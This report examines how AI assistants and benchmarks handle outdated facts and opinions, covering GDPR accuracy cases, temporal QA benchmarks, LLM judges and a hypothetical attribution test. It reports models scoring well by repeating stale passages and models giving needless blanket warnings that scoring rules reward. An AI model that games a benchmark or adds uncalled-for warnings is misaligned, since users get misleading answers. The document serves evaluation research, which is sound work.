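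The EBU toolkit defines a good answer as one that is accurate, gives enough context, separates opinion from fact and identifies its sources. It then lists the ways assistants fail, with examples. Three entries cover outdated information, confused chronology and outdated sources. Four cover quotations that are invented, altered, credited to the wrong speaker or not clearly marked. Two cover opinions that the assistant doesn't present as opinions or attributes wrongly.

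None of the toolkit's entries specifically covers an old opinion presented as current. "Dana thinks the library is unfit" could count as outdated information, but only if the journalist checking it knows Dana has changed her mind. Under a stricter test, the sentence would be unsupported because its only source is a post from 2021. Developers who use the toolkit to review answers should add an entry for this.

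The assistants in these studies used models that their developers have since replaced, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) mentioned plans to continue the research on a rolling basis. But in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 results. It also reported that 10% of people in an international survey used chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

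A more recent test is somewhat encouraging, though it examined a different problem. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda*, describes how NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, and the American broadcaster NPR asked chatbots and search engines about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Models that reject a known falsehood may still misquote a politician or treat an old interview as new, so the test can't show whether those errors have become rarer.

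### The legal duty to keep personal data accurate

In the European Union, accuracy about people is also a legal duty. Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". Organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is inaccurate for their purposes. Personal data includes opinions, so the rule can cover a forum post if somebody could identify its author.

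A record can be accurate about the past without being current. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about a trainee accountant's exam paper, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a candidate's answers are personal data. It also said that wrong answers don't make the data inaccurate, because the paper's purpose is to record what the candidate knew on the day of the exam. By the same reasoning, "Dana wrote in March 2021 that she would never use it" should remain accurate whatever she thinks now. "Dana thinks it is unfit" describes her present view, so whoever publishes it has more reason to keep it up to date. This is only an analogy, because the court has not applied this reasoning to an assistant's answer about somebody's opinions.

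An older case about a search engine is closer to what assistants do. A Spanish man objected that a Google search for his name returned newspaper notices from 1998 about a property auction to recover his debts. The notices were correct when they were printed, but he had settled the debts long before he objected. In 2014, the Court of Justice ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove such links if the information is no longer relevant, even when the newspaper is allowed to keep the page online. The court applied the GDPR's predecessor, which contained a similar duty of accuracy.

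In May 2024, the European data protection authorities' joint task force on ChatGPT concluded that warning users that output may be unreliable helps prevent misunderstandings, but doesn't by itself satisfy the accuracy principle. A general notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" therefore doesn't replace getting a person's details right.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has brought two complaints that test this principle. In April 2024, it complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. In March 2025, noyb complained on behalf of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children, in an answer that also contained true details about his family. Both cases involve false statements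 of fact rather than outdated opinions, and the complaints alone don't establish that OpenAI broke the law.

OpenAI reportedly had difficulty correcting what a model had learned in training, where no single entry holds a person's date of birth. Retrieved context is easier to correct. If Dana tells a developer she changed her mind in 2022, the developer can remove her post from the collection or store her correction beside it, without retraining the model.

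## Question-answering benchmarks for facts that change

To test whether an assistant handles changing facts correctly, researchers usually start with a benchmark, which is a set of questions with an answer key. The answer key can go out of date like any other document.

### Questions about a date and questions about now

A question that names a time, such as "Who was president of the United States in 2023?", has a permanent answer. An answer key from December 2024 would list Joe Biden as the answer to "Who is the president of the United States?", and that answer became wrong when Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025. The time named in a question also has to be precise enough to leave only one answer, which "January 2025" does not, because both men were president that month.

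Anyone who builds a benchmark from questions about current facts has to update the answers, date each question, or leave the answers fixed and accept that some will become outdated. Updating the answers takes work for as long as people use the benchmark, and dating the questions takes less. In a 2026 test described in *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, each question began with a statement such as "Today is February 10, 2026", so its answer stays correct. But a model that takes such a test in 2028 will search a web that includes many later pages, which changes the task.

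Many popular benchmarks are not updated after release. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) took five such benchmarks, selected the questions whose answers can change, and used search software to look up the current answers. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the benchmarks' answers to these questions no longer matched the current ones. One answer key from 2023 still gave China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it.

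The search software was right about 90% of the time in a manual check, so some of the mismatches are its errors. The 64% mismatch rate for BoolQ is especially doubtful because BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, where even random answers would disagree with the key only half the time.

When a benchmark's answer key is outdated, models lose points for correct answers. GPT-4o-mini lost points this way on 17% to 24% of the changeable questions, depending on the benchmark. BoolQ also supplies a passage with each question, and many of those passages are old. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched the current facts more often than they matched the key, by 2.7 percentage points. When the passages were included, its answers matched the key more often, by 12.2 points. A model can therefore raise its score on a benchmark that is no longer updated by repeating an outdated document.

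### From dated questions to automatic updates

The main designs up to 2024 appear below, based on descriptions by Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, and by Piryani and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Year | What it added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TimeQA | 2021 | About 20,000 questions tied to particular times, built from Wikidata facts and matching Wikipedia passages |
| SituatedQA | 2021 | Dates attached to realistic questions from earlier collections |
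| StreamingQA | 2022 | A large collection of dated news articles, with questions by people and language models |
| RealTime QA | 2023 | About 30 new multiple-choice questions a week, taken from news websites |
| FreshQA | 2023 | 600 fixed questions whose answers the maintainers keep up to date |
| PAT-Questions | 2024 | 6,172 questions about the present, with answers that software can update |

TimeQA's answers don't expire because each question specifies a time. RealTime QA instead replaced its questions every week. Its older questions have since become easy, and Stanford AIMS's catalogue entry *RealTime QA* lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes good models from better ones.

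Multiple-choice questions may also hide outdated knowledge. *When Facts Change* (2025) introduced evolveQA, a set of 922 questions about changes to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and about disease outbreaks. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) reported that accuracy on that set was 6% to 31% lower for facts that had changed. It also found that models often chose the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one when they had to write the answer, as assistants do for their users.

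PAT-Questions fills question templates from Wikidata, so software can refresh the answer key by reading the database again, but any errors in Wikidata carry over into the key. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) found that Wikidata's dates for athletes were often inaccurate, for example when a footballer was on loan, and took career records from a sports site instead. *EvoWiki* (2025), another self-updating set, separates stable facts from ones that have changed, because a model can score well overall while failing on the changed facts.

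### FreshQA's classes and grading rules

FreshQA's questions are meant to be ones that somebody might type into a search engine. They fall into four classes, each of which initially had 125 test questions.

| Class | When the answer changes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never-changing | Almost never | What breed of dog was Queen Elizabeth II famous for keeping? |
| Slow-changing | Over several years | How many vehicle models does Tesla offer? |
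| Fast-changing | Within a year or less | Which game won the Spiel des Jahres, a German board game award, most recently? |
| False-premise | The question contains a mistake | In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open? (He wasn't allowed to play.) |

Questions can move between classes. "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise in 2023, but would become a fast-changing question if he married again. The designers left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week and gave every remaining question a date for its next review.

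FreshQA's maintainers promise weekly updates and keep the old versions, so a researcher can grade a model's answer against the answer key that was current when the model gave it. But a list of versions saved by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, shows none between 18 December 2024 and 3 February 2025, a period that includes the change of US president. A FreshQA score is hard to interpret without the dates of the test and the answer key.

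Graders can apply a relaxed rule or a strict one. Under both, a response must give a definite, correct answer, and if the question has a false premise, the response must point that out. Under the relaxed rule, graders ignore other errors that don't significantly affect the main answer. Under the strict rule, they give no credit if anything in the response is false or outdated.

In April 2023, GPT-4 without search scored 46.4% under the relaxed rule and 28.6% under the strict one. Vu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to outdated answers, many of which began by mentioning the model's 2021 cutoff, and to refusals. When they added Google results with their dates to the prompt, the scores rose to 77.8% and 75.6%.

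Under the strict rule, if a response warns that its information might be outdated, graders accept it only when the fact clearly hasn't changed. The rule therefore doesn't penalize warnings about facts that are still true or reward warnings about facts that aren't. The score wouldn't help a developer choosing between two models tell useful warnings from needless ones.

Telling a model to check a question's premise before answering can improve its answers to false-premise questions but worsen its answers to ordinary ones. Vu and colleagues gave this instruction to models that already had search results. GPT-3.5's strict score on false-premise questions rose from 36.3% to 59.7%, but its score on ordinary questions fell from 62.5% to 27.1%. GPT-4 gained 6.4 points on false-premise questions and lost 2.9 on ordinary ones. A test made only of false-premise questions would miss these losses, which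 matter because an assistant has to answer valid questions as well as correct outdated premises.

### LiveNewsBench and answers from memory

If a model answers a question about now correctly, it may have searched well, or it may have remembered the answer from training. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *LiveNewsBench*, tried to separate the two by writing questions about events too recent for the models to have learned. Most of the process is automatic:

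1. Software collects major events from Wikipedia's archive of current events.
2. GPT-4.1 turns each event into a search query. The software looks for articles from about 100 reputable news outlets, published between 3 days before the event and 11 days after it.
3. GPT-4.1 removes articles about other events, which leaves an average of 5.3 for each event.
4. GPT-5.1 writes a question that needs information from several of the articles and has a short, factual answer that won't change.
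5. GPT-5.1 answers the question again from the articles. The software discards the question if the two answers differ, or if a further check finds that it breaks the guidelines.
6. A person accepts or rejects the questions that remain, until there are 200 for the main test.

The reviewer rejected about 15% of the questions that had passed every automatic check. A second, outside reviewer judged 100 of the same questions and agreed with the first on 92% of them. The whole release cost about $700, and the team plans to produce a new one every quarter. The first test set covers events from November and December 2025.

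The researchers then switched off internet access and compared their questions with FreshQA and with SealQA. *SealQA* (2025) introduced the latter for questions on which web searches return conflicting, noisy or irrelevant results, and SealQA-Hard is its broader set of difficult ones. These are the percentages that some of the models answered correctly from memory:

| Model, without search | LiveNewsBench | FreshQA | FreshQA, fast-changing only | SealQA-Hard |
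| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 74.3% | 46.8% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 72.2% | 47.4% | 31.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 70.8% | 42.9% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.0% | 65.7% | 34.4% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 61.0% | 40.9% | 31.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro's 74.3% without search is close to the 75.6% GPT-4 scored with search in 2023, though GPT-4 answered an older version of the questions. But the 74.3% overstates how much a model can know about the present from memory, because many FreshQA questions, such as the one about the Queen's dogs, don't need a search. Only 154 of the 600 questions are fast-changing, and Gemini 3 Pro's scores overall and on those questions imply that it got about 84% of the others right.

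The 46.8% on fast-changing questions is more surprising. Some of those answers probably hadn't changed since the model's training ended, because the category includes answers that take up to a year to change. Others may have changed and changed back. Vu and colleagues give the example of the television series *Succession*, which won the Emmy for best drama in 2020 and was again the latest winner when they wrote. A model with data from 2021 would name *Succession* because of its 2020 win, and the benchmark would mark that outdated answer correct.

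Models answered up to 21.5% of the LiveNewsBench questions correctly without search, partly by reasoning. When asked which US agency had struck a dock in Venezuela, several guessed the CIA because of its history of covert operations. The scores are low partly because the events are recent and partly because the questions are hard, since a detail that takes several articles to find would be hard to remember even from an old event.

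GPT-5.2's score on LiveNewsBench rose from 21.5% without search to 74.0% with up to five searches and five page visits. Under the same limits, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 13.0% to 82.0% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 20.5% to 60.5%. This gain measures searching better than the final score does, and researchers could report it for any benchmark by running the test with and without search.

The gain still depends heavily on the software around the model. GPT-5.2 scored 90.0% with OpenAI's own search service, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40.0% with Anthropic's. Small differences may mean little, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 70.0% when allowed three searches, 60.5% with five and 74.5% with seven. The model also opened an average of 0.6 pages per question and relied mostly on short extracts in the search results. Walters and colleagues found more stale answers when models opened no page, but LiveNewsBench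 can't show whether the same happened here.

Zhang and colleagues excluded questions whose answers might change, which keeps the answer key from expiring. The question of which agency struck the dock, for example, has a settled answer, so no older page gives a different answer that was once right. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can find new information, but not whether it can reject old information. The team is working on an extension for answers that change.

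The questions will also become less useful over time. The published scores are for models from 2025 and earlier. Anthropic's current models have a training cutoff of June 2026, so they have probably learned about many of the events in the first test set, and a high score on those questions would be weak evidence that they search well.

### Passages from the wrong period

In FreshQA and LiveNewsBench, the model or its search software has to find the evidence. Other benchmarks deliberately supply a misleading passage. Ouyang and colleagues used old versions of Wikipedia articles. Zhu and colleagues paired questions about a past date with passages giving the current fact, and questions about the present, which they set at 31 December 2024, with passages giving an old fact. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the answer key.

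| Model | Past date, no passage | Past date, newer passage | Present, no passage | Present, older passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 72.0 | 57.3 | 70.5 | 61.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.3 | 61.2 | 68.5 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.5 | 26.6 | 54.7 | 38.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.4 | 10.8 | 53.1 | 42.1 |
| Phi-4 | 47.8 | 10.0 | 51.0 | 42.7 |

Newer passages misled most of these models more than older passages did. On average, the models lost 48% of their original score when given a newer passage and 18% when given an older one. A user who asks whether Dana's library supported streaming in 2022 could therefore get a wrong "yes" from an assistant that has read only today's documentation. Benchmarks that always treat the newest passage as correct can't detect this error.

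Dates in the passages helped. When the researchers removed them from the newer passages, GPT-4o repeated the passage in 40% of its answers, up from 15%, and Qwen2.5-72B did so in 88%, up from 64%. The danger is probably smaller in ordinary use, because in this experiment GPT-4o wrote each passage specifically about the misleading fact. Passages that a search engine retrieved from Wikipedia did less harm to most models, partly because many were off topic.

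The benchmark also tests whether models recall dated facts, decline impossible questions and reason about time. GPT-4o put two events in the right order 95% of the time. When it had to work out a date and then recall who held a position on that date, it scored 45% if the question gave the interval in days and 60% if it gave the interval in years. Software that calculates the age of a source before the model reads it would remove one chance for error.

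Much of this doesn't show in the overall averages. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 51%, but it answered only 3% of the questions about the past correctly when the prompt contained a newer passage. Its 98% score for declining to answer questions about 2050 raised the average.

Özer and Yıldız (2025), in *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, used real documents instead of generated ones. For their Temporal Wiki benchmark, they paired questions such as "Which team did LeBron James play for in 2014?" with saved copies of the subject's Wikipedia page. One copy was from soon after the year in the question, and another was the latest available. They removed tables and lists, so the model had to find the answer in prose.

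Llama-3.1-70B answered 62% of the questions correctly without any document. The researchers then looked separately at the questions it got right and those it got wrong.

| Material given to Llama-3.1-70B | Correct, of those it had got right | Correct, of those it had got wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole page from soon after the year | 83% | 65% |
| Whole latest page | 76% | 62% |
| Selected passages from the latest page | 90% | 77% |
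| Facts extracted into a dated list | 90% | 81% |

When given the latest page, the model got wrong about a quarter of the questions it had answered correctly from memory. The page still improved overall accuracy. Across both groups of questions, the model answered about 71% correctly with the whole latest page, 85% with selected passages and 87% with the dated list, compared with 62% from memory. A benchmark that reported only the overall gain would miss the answers that the page changed from right to wrong.

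A model makes the dated list by extracting single facts from each document, much as in Yadav's memory system. The list helped more in the second benchmark, Unified Clark, which combines all the dated news articles about a person or organisation into one document. Its questions require every answer over time, such as all the teams LeBron James has played for. Llama-3.1-70B scored 43% with the whole document, 68% with selected passages and 76% with the list. GPT-4o mini scored 47%, 48% and 69%.

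Right answers in Unified Clark include old facts, so a system that hides every superseded fact would fail. Both benchmarks used language models to grade answers, and Llama-3.1-70B was both a grader and one of the models tested, which might have favoured it.

### Two correct answers

Suppose a benchmark includes the question "Does the library support streaming?" and the key is "yes". One assistant answers:

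"Yes, the library supports streaming."

Another answers:

"Yes, since June 2023, according to the release notes. The forum post that contradicts this is from 2021. If you run a release from before June 2023, you'll need to upgrade."

Both answers get full marks. A user whose company still runs a 2022 release may read the first answer and write code that fails. From the second, they would learn what to do, how to check the claim, and why they may have read the opposite.

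Answers marked wrong can differ just as much. "The library doesn't support streaming" scores zero, and so does "A forum user wrote in March 2021 that it didn't, and I found nothing newer, so check the release notes", although the second answer would probably lead the user to the truth. Ouyang and colleagues partly accounted for this difference by deducting a point for a wrong answer but not for "Unsure". Cattan and colleagues went further by grading whether an answer presented disagreement between sources appropriately.

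Attribution is harder to check with an answer key. Suppose a third assistant replies, "Yes, but Dana considers it unfit for production." FreshQA's relaxed rule would give full marks because the main answer is right. The strict rule covers every claim in the response, but, as with the EBU toolkit, a grader is unlikely to know what Dana thinks today.

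## Testing warnings, attributions and automatic judges

If a test only counts how often an assistant warns users about stale sources, a model that warns about every source will get a perfect score. *Small public-safe eval pack for live-info honesty, nonexistent uploads, and impossible dates*, a set of seven test cases that a developer posted on OpenAI's forum in March 2026, has this weakness. Three of the cases are questions about live facts, such as current prices. A model fails if it answers without giving a source or admitting that it can't check. All six models failed both price questions, which is a real fault. But a model that began every reply with "I can't verify live information" would probably pass, and none of the seven cases seems to penalise a needless warning.

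To expose such a model, a test also needs sources that still hold. The *catch rate* is the share of stale sources that the model warns about, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of current sources that it warns about. A simple way to combine them is

discrimination = catch rate − false-alarm rate.

In the earlier example of 100 answers, five of them stale, the assistant that warned about every answer has a catch rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%. Its discrimination, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, is zero, the same as for an assistant that never warns. The assistant that warned about ten answers, four of them stale, scores 80% − 6% = 74 points. This measure gives the two rates equal weight, which makes no sense for a drug dose, where a missed warning can do more harm than a false alarm. Developers should therefore report both rates as well as the difference.

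### Matched items

A model can still score well on both counts for the wrong reason. If every stale source in a test dates from 2015 and every current one from 2026, the model can pass by warning about anything old. Test writers can prevent this with *matched items*, which are questions that differ only in the detail that decides the right answer.

That detail can be the question date. With Dana's post and the 2023 release note in the context, "doesn't support streaming" is right for a question about 2022 and wrong for a question about today. The detail can also be the event that made the statement outdated. A developer could replace the release note with one from the same day that announces a different feature. A model that goes only by the age of Dana's post would respond the same way with either note and be wrong in one case.

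Shah and colleagues used matched items to test whether LLM judges, which are language models that grade or check another model's answer, could spot answers that cited a replaced RFC. The RFC Editor, which publishes these internet standards, keeps an index of which document replaced which, so nobody had to label the answers. The researchers chose 48 cases in which a single newer RFC had replaced an older one. Every question had the form "As of this date, which document specifies this subject?", and every answer cited one document. The table shows the four kinds of item. Its main example is RFC 6312, a document about mobile networks that RFC 6342 replaced in August 2011, a month after it came out.

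| Item | Document cited | Question date | Right verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault | RFC 6312 | October 2026 | Wrong, because RFC 6342 has replaced it |
| Control | RFC 6342 | October 2026 | Correct |
| Date control | RFC 6312 | Before August 2011 | Correct, because the replacement didn't exist yet |
| Decoy | An RFC that a newer one updated without replacing, such as RFC 6810 | After the update | Correct, because it is still in force |

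A pilot showed that date controls are useful. Given the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, Qwen2.5-32B caught 42 of the 48 faults, about as many as much stronger models. But it also flagged 43 of the 48 date controls, so it was flagging old citations whatever the date of the question. Its discrimination was −2 points. When the researchers added two worked examples to the prompt, one showing a correct answer it should accept, the false alarms fell from 43 to 5.

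The judges also had to choose a reason for each objection from a short list. A fault counted as caught only if the judge named the cited document and chose "superseded". The reasons matter most when the answer is correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to 22 of the 48 answers that cited the current RFC, but it never chose "superseded" for them. Shah and colleagues suspect that the wording of the questions provoked these objections, since each question used the older document's title. If the test had counted every objection, Gemini's false-alarm rate for superseded documents would have been 46% instead of zero.

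### When the judge has an incomplete record

Developers often give a judge a record of which documents are still in force. With a correct record, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught all 48 faults, and Gemma 4 26B, a smaller open model, caught 47. The record also reduced their false alarms on decoys. But a program that looked up each document in the record would have caught all 48 with no false alarms, so this result is weak evidence of the judges' ability.

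Real records have gaps, so Shah and colleagues removed a random half of the replacements from the record, which left 24 replaced documents listed as "in force". The judges could still work out each replacement from the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The table shows how many of those 24 faults each judge caught without the record and with four versions of it.

| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning about gaps |
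| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. The wording "no replacement recorded" was true but hardly helped. An assistant's search tool that returns "no newer version found" might also make a judge do worse, even when the newer version is in the context.

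Two other versions helped three of the judges. One introduced the line as an unverified note from an automated tagger, and the other added a warning that the record omitted some replacements. Gemini and GPT-5.5 recovered most or all of the catches they had lost. Claude caught as many as it had when the record was absent, but it had lost only eight catches, too few for the recovery to be statistically significant. Gemma recovered few.

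The false alarms came back too. These are the numbers of decoys, out of 48, that each judge wrongly called replaced or not yet published:

| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning about gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
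| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The record was correct about every decoy, so a judge that compared the record with the texts case by case would have had no reason to raise more false alarms. Shah and colleagues infer that the judges mostly switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts. Some of the false alarms are debatable, though. For example, RFC 8210 describes a newer version of the protocol in RFC 6810, and a reader might well prefer it even though the older document is officially in force.

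Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how common each kind of citation is. Suppose a company's assistant writes 1,000 answers, of which 20 cite a replaced document missing from the record and 300 cite a document that was updated but not replaced. At GPT-5.5's rates, calling the record an unverified note would catch about 12 more bad citations and raise about 60 more false alarms. That may be acceptable for legal advice if a lawyer reviews each alarm, but probably not if the software deletes every answer that the automatic judge rejects.

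For most of the faults they missed, the judges raised no objection at all. This was true of all 23 of Gemini's misses with the "in force" record. The researchers later added "the record and the evidence disagree" to the list of reasons, and Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 faults. It had apparently detected many of the conflicts but had no way to report them. The other judges chose this reason three times at most, so the original list of reasons doesn't explain why they raised no objection.

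The size of the drop depends on which replacements are missing. When the researchers removed a different random half, which shared 12 replacements with the first, Gemini's catches fell from 22 to 4, GPT-5.5's from 24 to 10, Claude's from 19 to 12 and Gemma's from 17 to 0. But in the pilot, Claude had kept 10 of 11 catches. The overall drop looks reliable for these four judges, though the differences between them may not be.

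The judges also seem to have relied on how similar two documents looked. Without the record, they caught between 29 and 33 of the 33 faults in which the old and new titles were nearly identical. Of the 15 faults with different titles, GPT-5.5 caught 13, Gemini 11, Claude 7 and Gemma 2. A forum post and a release note share neither a title nor a format, so these results probably overstate how well a judge would detect that one refutes the other.

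### Existing tests that involve opinions

A judge can check an index to see whether a cited standard has been replaced, but no index records when people change their minds. No published benchmark seems to test directly whether a model presents somebody's old view as current. Cao and colleagues' undated questions about politicians can't test this.

Other benchmarks do involve changes of position. *Misleading through Inconsistency* (2025) tests whether models can detect contradictory political statements. One of its examples is Germany's Green Party, which gave up its long opposition to arms exports after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A model that detects the contradiction still has to report which position is later. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), a model reads a post and a reply and predicts whether the reply changed the poster's view. This tests how well a model guesses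 whether a view changed, but an assistant reporting on Dana shouldn't guess.

*DEBATE* (2025) has data that a developer could adapt into a test. Its participants privately rated their opinion on a six-point scale, discussed the topic with three other people in turn, and then rated their opinion again. The researchers studied whether models playing these people would change their opinions realistically, but the records also show who changed their mind, which a forum rarely does. The test could give a model only the first rating and check whether it reports that rating as the person's final view.

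The nearest published test is *STALE*, which concerns the user's own life. In one of its 400 scenarios, a user mentions cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The benchmark then probes the model in three ways:

- It asks directly whether the user still cycles to work.
- It asks for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day".
- It asks for a commuting plan without mentioning either the bike or the leg.

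Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the existing models, with 55.2% overall. When the newer message concerned the same fact as the older one, such as a move to another city, it passed 92% of the direct questions, 71% of the ordinary requests and only 30% of the questions that assumed the old fact. If models handle changed opinions the same way, an assistant might correctly say, when asked, that Dana has changed her mind, yet accept the outdated premise when a user asks, "Why does Dana refuse to use it?"

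Every scenario in *STALE* contains an outdated memory, so the score doesn't penalise a model for doubting memories that are still accurate. The researchers' own memory system raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly by rejecting outdated assumptions, but this result is hard to interpret because the test doesn't measure how many valid memories the system would also reject.

### A worked test of attribution

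The following hypothetical benchmark shows how a developer could test attribution with matched items. The question date is December 2026, and every item includes Dana's post from March 2021, shortened to "I'd never use it in production." Two items add an October 2026 post in which Dana reverses her view: "We moved it into production this spring and I'm glad we did." Another instead adds a post from the same day in which she repeats her objection: "I tried it again this spring and I'd still never use it in production."

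| Item | Posts in the context | Question | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post alone | 2021 | What does Dana think of using the library in production? | "In March 2021, Dana wrote that she would never do it. Nothing later shows what she thinks now." |
| Reversal | 2021 and the reversal | The same | "In October 2026, Dana wrote that she was glad to have moved it into production." |
| Reaffirmation | 2021 and the repeated objection | The same | "In October 2026, Dana wrote that she would still never do it." |
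| Question about 2021 | 2021 and the reversal | What did Dana think of it in 2021? | "In March 2021, Dana wrote that she would never do it." |

The first three items differ only in what Dana posted later, if anything. The question about 2021 uses the same posts as the reversal item and changes only the period. A model that always reports the newest post will get the 2021 question wrong.

Each answer gets up to four marks, one for each of these:

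- **Factual accuracy:** The answer reports the right remark, credits it to Dana and adds nothing to it.
- **Dating:** The answer gives the date of the remark.
- **Tense:** The verb fits the age of the remark and the period in the question. The present tense is acceptable for Dana's current view if her post is from October 2026, but not if the only evidence is from 2021.
- **Warning:** With the post alone, the answer makes clear that Dana's present view is unknown. In the other three items, it doesn't suggest that the remark may be out of date.

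The mark for accuracy depends only on what the posts support. An answer that said "The library is unfit for production" without mentioning Dana would lose the mark, because it would present her opinion as fact. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of how models answer questions about documents, found that they sometimes made this mistake, as when one gave a senator's view of TikTok without naming the senator.

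One hypothetical model, Model A, always gives a date and adds a warning. Another, Model B, reports the newest post in the present tense and never adds a warning.

| Item | Model A | Marks | Model B | Marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post alone | "In March 2021, Dana wrote that she would never use it in production, but she may have changed her mind." | 4 | "Dana would never use it in production." | 1 |
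| Reversal | "In October 2026, Dana wrote that she was glad to have moved it into production, but she may have changed her mind." | 3 | "Dana is glad she moved it into production." | 3 |
| Reaffirmation | "In October 2026, Dana wrote that she would still never use it in production, but she may have changed her mind." | 3 | "Dana would never use it in production." | 3 |
| Question about 2021 | "In March 2021, Dana wrote that she would never use it in production, but she may have changed her mind." | 3 | "Dana is glad she moved it into production." | 1 |

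Model A gets 13 of the 16 marks and Model B gets 8. Breaking the totals down by type of mark is more useful:

| Mark | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual accuracy | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Dating | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Tense | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Warning | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Model A warns on all four items, though only one needs a warning, so its discrimination (the warning rate on items that need one minus the rate on items that don't) is 100% − 100% = 0. Model B never warns, so its discrimination is 0% − 0% = 0. Model B seems better at warnings only because three of the four items don't need one. Neither model takes the evidence into account when deciding whether to warn. A correct-answer benchmark would miss this, since it would give Model A full marks and Model B three out of four.

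A real test would need many such sets, with different people, subjects and intervals. With 50 sets, a false-alarm rate of 10% on one kind of item would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The developer should also shuffle the posts, and should add an unrelated October 2026 post by Dana to the first item because a model could otherwise learn to warn whenever it sees only one post. A fifth item could ask "Why does Dana refuse to use it?" after the reversal, since *STALE* found that models are weakest when the question assumes the old state.

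### Model Spec Evals and SpecEval

Developers' published rules already ask for much of this behaviour, so tests of those rules might be expected to cover it. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of 596 prompts that test how well models follow its Model Spec. Each prompt tests one of 225 clauses and comes with a short note on what counts as compliance (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). GPT-5 Thinking grades each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the response passes if the median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

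Some of the prompts may involve outdated information, since they cover every section on text conversations and the Model Spec lists outdated information as a cause of uncertainty. But the announcement describes no prompt about outdated sources or absent people. There are fewer than three prompts per clause on average, so a model that failed every prompt on a typical clause would score only about half a percentage point lower overall. Guo and Wolfe call the result a "low-resolution view". The release also came before the August and October 2026 versions of the Model Spec, which added the guidance on capabilities and limits and on memories and other context.

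*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an outside audit from the previous year, tested more prompts per rule. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 prompts for each of 46 statements in OpenAI's Model Spec, and did the same for documents from Anthropic and Google. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were also among the models tested, then judged whether each response complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with Anthropic's document 84% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash complied with Google's 64% of the time. The paper closely examines statements about encouragement, refusals and imminent harm, but reports no separate result for outdated information.

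The audit's main comparison would also be poor at finding stale answers, because the judge comes from the same developer as the models it judges. If GPT-4.1 was trained on outdated claims that a library lacks streaming, it may repeat them as a candidate and then approve them as a judge. For questions about changing facts, the judge's prompt needs to include the question date and current evidence.

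### Fixing the date

The date in the prompt can affect results even when the questions aren't about time. Many systems insert today's date automatically, so the prompt for the same test changes each day. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, varied only this date for six open models on questions whose answers didn't depend on it. Switching between two dates from 2024 to 2026 changed a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse. Moving the date by one day changed 4.3%.

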